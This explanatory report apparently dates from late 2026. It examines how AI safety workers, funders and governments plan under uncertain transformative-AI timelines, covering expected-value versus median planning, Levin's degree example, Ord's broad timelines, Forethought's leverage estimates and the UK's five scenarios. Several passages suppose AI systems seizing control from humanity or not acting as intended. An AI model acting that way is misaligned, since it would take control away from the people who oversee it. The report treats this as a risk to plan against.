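Altman similarly warned in November 2026 that many hardware suppliers were planning around the same few buyers, according to Duprey's *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors* (2026). Each supplier may have a sensible central forecast and a hedge, but they would all miss their forecasts together if those buyers cut back. Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026) reports that technology shares fell in December on news that OpenAI had missed revenue targets.

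Altman has rejected government bailouts and said that AI companies that fail commercially should be left to the market. A government can easily agree to that when only one company is in trouble, but would find it much harder to keep its word if the failure of one large buyer threatened that buyer's suppliers and the banks and pension funds that had lent to them.

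## AI safety work: planning around a median arrival date

People who work on AI safety must plan their careers before they know when transformative AI will arrive, much as AI developers must order computing power before they know what customers will pay for it. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world dramatically, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress, and safety workers want their work to produce results before it arrives. A common shortcut is to treat the median of a forecast as a deadline. A student whose median is four years away then gives up on a five-year PhD, and a funder turns down a research group that would need six years to produce anything.

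### What a date leaves out

The same work can be worth a lot if AI arrives early and little if it arrives late, or the reverse. The expected-value rule therefore weights each possible date by its probability and by the difference the work would make in that case:

value of a plan = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ,

where pᵢ is the probability that transformative AI arrives in period i and dᵢ is the good the work would do if it did. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI arrives before 2029. An urgent project would do 6 units of good in that case and 1 otherwise, so its value is 2.5. A slow project would do nothing in that case and 3 units otherwise, so its value is 2.1. The urgent project is better, but someone who planned on the median date, which is after 2029, would choose the slow one. The slow project becomes the better choice only if the chance of early arrival is below 25%.

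### The master's degree

Trevor Levin applies this reasoning to a career decision in *Timelines to what?*, a June 2026 post on Multiplier, the blog of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. In his example, someone who wants to work on AI policy is considering a master's degree that would run from January 2027 to December 2028. With the degree, they would do 40% more good per year than in the entry-level job they could start now, but this advantage would disappear after 2036. Suppose they plan around a median date for transformative AI of the end of 2033. Starting work now gives them seven years worth 1 unit each, and taking the degree gives them five years worth 1.4 units each. Both options total 7 units.

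When Levin uses the whole distribution of arrival dates, getting the degree is slightly better. Five equally likely dates, invented for this report, give the same result. The table covers the good done through the end of 2036.

| Transformative AI arrives | Start work now | Take the degree |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 1 | 0 |
| End of 2030 | 4 | 2.8 |
| End of 2033 (median) | 7 | 7 |
| End of 2036 | 10 | 11.2 |
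| Later | 10 | 11.2 |
| *Average* | *6.4* | *6.44* |

The degree loses about as much if AI arrives early as it gains if AI arrives late, so a small change in the assumptions can reverse the result. If the earliest date were the end of 2028, the student would miss two useful years instead of one, and starting work now would be better, by 6.6 to 6.44.

Median planning also overreacts when forecasts change. Suppose there is now a 60% chance that AI arrives at the end of 2028 and a 40% chance that it arrives after 2036. The median is 2028, so a median planner would consider the degree worthless. But its expected value is 4.48, only 14% less than the 5.2 expected from starting work now.

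### When the important decisions come

Levin also doubts that AI's arrival is the right thing to forecast. Governments and companies have probably made some important decisions about AI already, and they will make others, such as how to use it, after it becomes very powerful. He therefore uses a distribution of when the important decisions will come, based on rough figures that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt endorsed in conversation. He then adjusts this distribution for leverage, which is how much difference one person's work can make. He assumes that leverage is three times as high before 2029 as in 2029–2036, and a third as high after 2036 as in that middle period.

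| Weight on each period (%) | Before 2029 | 2029–32 | 2033–36 | After 2036 | Score, start now | Score, degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of decisions | 15 | 25 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 63 |
| Importance and leverage | 44 | 24 | 19 | 13 | 87 | 61 |

The scores add up the weights of the periods in which the person works, with a 40% bonus for the degree. They leave out the years after 2036, which are the same either way. Weighting by importance alone makes the degree's lead clearer, because the student misses a period with only 15% of the important decisions. When the weights also include leverage, starting now scores much better.

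Levin says the leverage figures may be totally wrong, since he adapted them from answers to a slightly different question in an internal 2024 survey. But starting now is still better if early work has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in 2029–2036. At his figure of three times, the degree would have to double the graduate's yearly impact to break even. Levin is on leave from a master's programme and does not expect to go back.

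### Broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that almost everyone should have a wide distribution of arrival dates, because well-informed experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and many of them are very uncertain themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of short timelines, had a median of 2030 when Ord wrote, but gave a 10% chance of arrival after 2050. Ord's own median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away.

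Ord thinks a single date is bad for planning as well as communication. Kokotajlo's distribution gave a 28% chance that transformative AI would arrive in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A planner who assumed the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong. Ord also warns officials against choosing whichever credible date they prefer. He compares this to a mayor ignoring a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year.

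Slow projects often remain worthwhile under this kind of calculation. Ord had thought it was too late to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have much effect. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. On Kokotajlo's distribution, it would keep less than half. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have much effect, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

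Late arrival also changes which plans make sense. Ord notes that by 2035 China might lead in chips, today's leading AI companies might have failed, and unemployment might have changed public opinion about regulation. He therefore recommends less work tailored to today's companies and politicians. He also advises against claims that would discredit AI safety advocates if the world looked much the same in ten years.

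### The case for extra weight on early dates

Ord accepts that early arrival can deserve more weight than its probability alone would justify. If AI comes soon, few people will have had time to work on the risks, so each can make more difference. They also know more about the situation they are preparing for, including which companies and governments are likely to be involved.

Early arrival may also be more dangerous, because society has less time to prepare. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, with a 30% risk of catastrophe, and an 80% chance of arriving late, with a 2.5% risk. The early case then accounts for 6 of the 8 percentage points of total risk, but it does not always deserve most of the effort. Someone who thinks early arrival would almost certainly end in disaster, whatever anyone does, may achieve more by preparing for later dates.

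Another argument is that plans are easier to delay than to bring forward. Someone who prepares for 2028 can still start a longer project if AI hasn't arrived by then, whereas someone who prepares for 2040 cannot recover the lost years if it arrives in 2028. Flexible flood defences have the same option value. But the argument doesn't apply to work that has to build up gradually. In 2009, Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to donate much of their income. It took 17 years to pass 10,000 members, and its founders could not have reached that number by the same date if they had started ten years later and worked harder.

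### Leverage depends on the work

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) challenges the assumption that one set of leverage figures can suit everyone. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For work against AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity, the benefit is

reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover.

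For work that aims to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing a coup that uses AI, it is

improvement in the future × chance of avoiding a takeover.

Forethought estimates the value of the future by multiplying the chances of avoiding four kinds of failure. Two researchers, Mia and Will, made separate estimates. Each chance is conditional on no AI takeover and none of the failures in the rows above it.

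| Chance of | Mia: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | Will: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people | 76 / 80 / 75% | 80.1 / 86.5 / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97 / 96 / 95% | 98.5 / 97 / 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57 / 65 / 55% | 16.0 / 19.5 / 13.7% |
| Avoiding later failures of reflection or bargaining | 50 / 55 / 40% | 34.5 / 41.6 / 40.1% |
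| *Product* | *0.21 / 0.27 / 0.16* | *0.044 / 0.068 / 0.042* |

Mia's published total for 2045 is 0.14, but her figures multiply to 0.16. The two researchers' estimates of how good the future is likely to be in the 2027 case differ about fivefold, but this matters little when comparing dates because only the ratios between dates count. By both sets of estimates, preventing a takeover is worth roughly 30–50% more in 2035 than in 2027. Someone who could cut the risk by one percentage point in 2035 would therefore need to be able to cut it by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027 to justify focusing on the earlier date.

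Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may pass this test. Funders probably do not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well before new organisations have time to grow. Forethought concludes that efforts to prevent a takeover have the most leverage if AI arrives in 2 to 10 years, with direct work best suited to the shorter end of that range and funding to the longer end. Work to improve the long-term future has the most leverage if AI takes more than 10 years to arrive, because humanity is then more likely to have avoided a takeover. Forethought is unsure whether such work can also achieve more in that case.

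These figures are guesses, as Mia and Will acknowledge. Much depends on which country leads. Mia thinks an American coup is most likely if AI arrives suddenly in 2027, but that by 2045 most of the danger of extreme concentration of power comes from China gaining a decisive advantage. The researchers had expected later arrival to lead to a better future, but changed their minds after considering China's growing influence. They add that they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day, so a 30% difference is too small to base a career on.

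The estimates also leave out how likely each date is. If someone gives 2027 a 40% chance and 2045 a 5% chance, work aimed at 2045 needs eight times the leverage of work aimed at 2027 to be equally valuable. None of the ratios in the table is close to eight, so a big change in the forecast can easily outweigh them.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive have changed a lot this year and still disagree. In the spring, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported a median of 2050 among AI experts. That median is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Including the other 20% would move the median to the late 2050s.

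In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect AI far sooner. They belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The table compares their forecast with the earlier ones. Much of the disagreement is real, but some comes from different definitions.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | Most of the panel agree that AI outperforms the top tenth of professionals in nearly all non-physical work | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
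| Ord | AI that could take over the world and is doubling the rate of scientific progress | Median 2038 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

A median that moves quickly is a poor basis for planning a two-year degree. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028 after three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. By November, every member of the group who gave a forecast expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

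Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that most such updates should not affect anyone with a strong plan. Her own plan, to campaign for a pause in AI development, makes sense whether AI is two years away or twenty. This resembles robust satisficing and is good advice for someone with such a plan. It helps less in deciding on the master's degree, whose value depends directly on the date, or in dividing a grant budget between urgent research and training students.

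### Learning from forecasts that were too slow

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

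Other forecasts were more accurate or erred in the other direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath and the result was 40.7%, but they underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. Todd points out that most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

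Forecasters who repeatedly underestimated the pace of AI progress should move the centre of their distribution earlier. But ten low forecasts count for less than ten separate pieces of evidence if one cause explains them all. Todd says his early forecasts were too low mainly because he did not know whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last. If it had ended, most of his forecasts could have been too high. The record is also better evidence about what AI can do than about when it will transform the economy, so it is weaker evidence about a date that depends on both.

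The size of a forecasting error is evidence about how wide the forecast should have been. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was making AI research progress 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. Under their most aggressive model from three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up at least that large by November was less than 4%. Suppose they had put 80% probability on that model and 20% on a wider one, under which the chance was 20%. After the surprise, the models' probabilities are proportional to 0.8 × 0.04 and 0.2 × 0.20, so the wider model is now the more likely one, at about 56%.

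An earlier median arrival date doesn't justify a narrower distribution. Suppose transformative AI needs between 5 and 20 more years of progress at the historical pace. The research group METR estimates that progress at Anthropic is now about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If progress everywhere continued at a pace within that range, transformative AI would arrive in between 1.7 years (5/3) and about 15 years (20/1.3). Further acceleration would make it arrive earlier, and obstacles or a deliberate slowdown would make it arrive later. Planners can reasonably put much more weight on 2027 and 2028 than they did a year ago and still keep a substantial chance of the late 2030s.

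### Dividing the work

A field can divide its people between preparing for early and late arrival, while one person can rarely split a career that way. If each doubling of the number of people preparing for a period adds the same amount of value, multiplied by that period's weight, then the best share of people for each period equals its weight. On Levin's figures, a field of 100 people would have 44 working on decisions before 2029 and 13 on decisions after 2036. The field could divide its people this way even if every member had the same median date.

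Nobody has a full count of who is working on what in AI safety, so it is hard to tell whether funders and researchers have misallocated effort. Levin is not sure that the field's current division of effort is far from the one his weights imply. Ord thinks governments and academics do too little to prepare for early arrival, while AI safety specialists may do too little work that takes five years or more. The clearest mistake would be to reject every slow project because it would finish after the median date.

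### The British government's five scenarios

Governments can also plan for AI without choosing a central case. Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, describes five possible worlds for British departments to test their policies against:

- In Slow Burn, progress slows and few organisations adopt AI, so disruption is limited.
- In Open Frontier, progress also slows, but widely available AI causes considerable job losses and security problems.
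- In Augmented Growth, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks, and workers adapt during an economic boom.
- In Transformation Economy, AI is about as capable but replaces many workers, and most of the profits go overseas.
- In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and systems that do not act as intended pose severe risks.

The scenarios combine six uncertainties, including how capable AI becomes, how widely people use it and how far countries cooperate. For the first version, in 2023, officials began with 32 combinations of extreme outcomes, removed the implausible ones, and asked experts to choose the five most diverse and informative from a shortlist of 13. These five cover a better spread than Britain had for pandemics, where planners considered a catastrophe and a tiny outbreak with nothing in between. The scenarios assume no new action by the British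 government, so departments can compare the results of acting and not acting.

The Government Office for Science does not estimate how likely each scenario is. Departments should not assign each one a 20% chance, because the experts chose them for variety, and the future could combine several or move from one to another. Expert opinion on Take-Off also varies widely. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of a similar level of AI before 2028 at 35–65%, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of a less demanding milestone by 2039 at about one in four or less.

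Departments will still need rough probabilities when they decide what to fund. Suppose a £100 million programme to keep essential services running would save £400 million in Take-Off and nothing in the other four scenarios. The programme is worth funding if the chance of Take-Off is above 25%. Officials have to decide whether the chance is above that threshold, but they need not agree on an exact figure. If the same programme also saved £150 million in Transformation Economy, and that scenario had a 40% chance, the threshold for Take-Off would fall to 10%.
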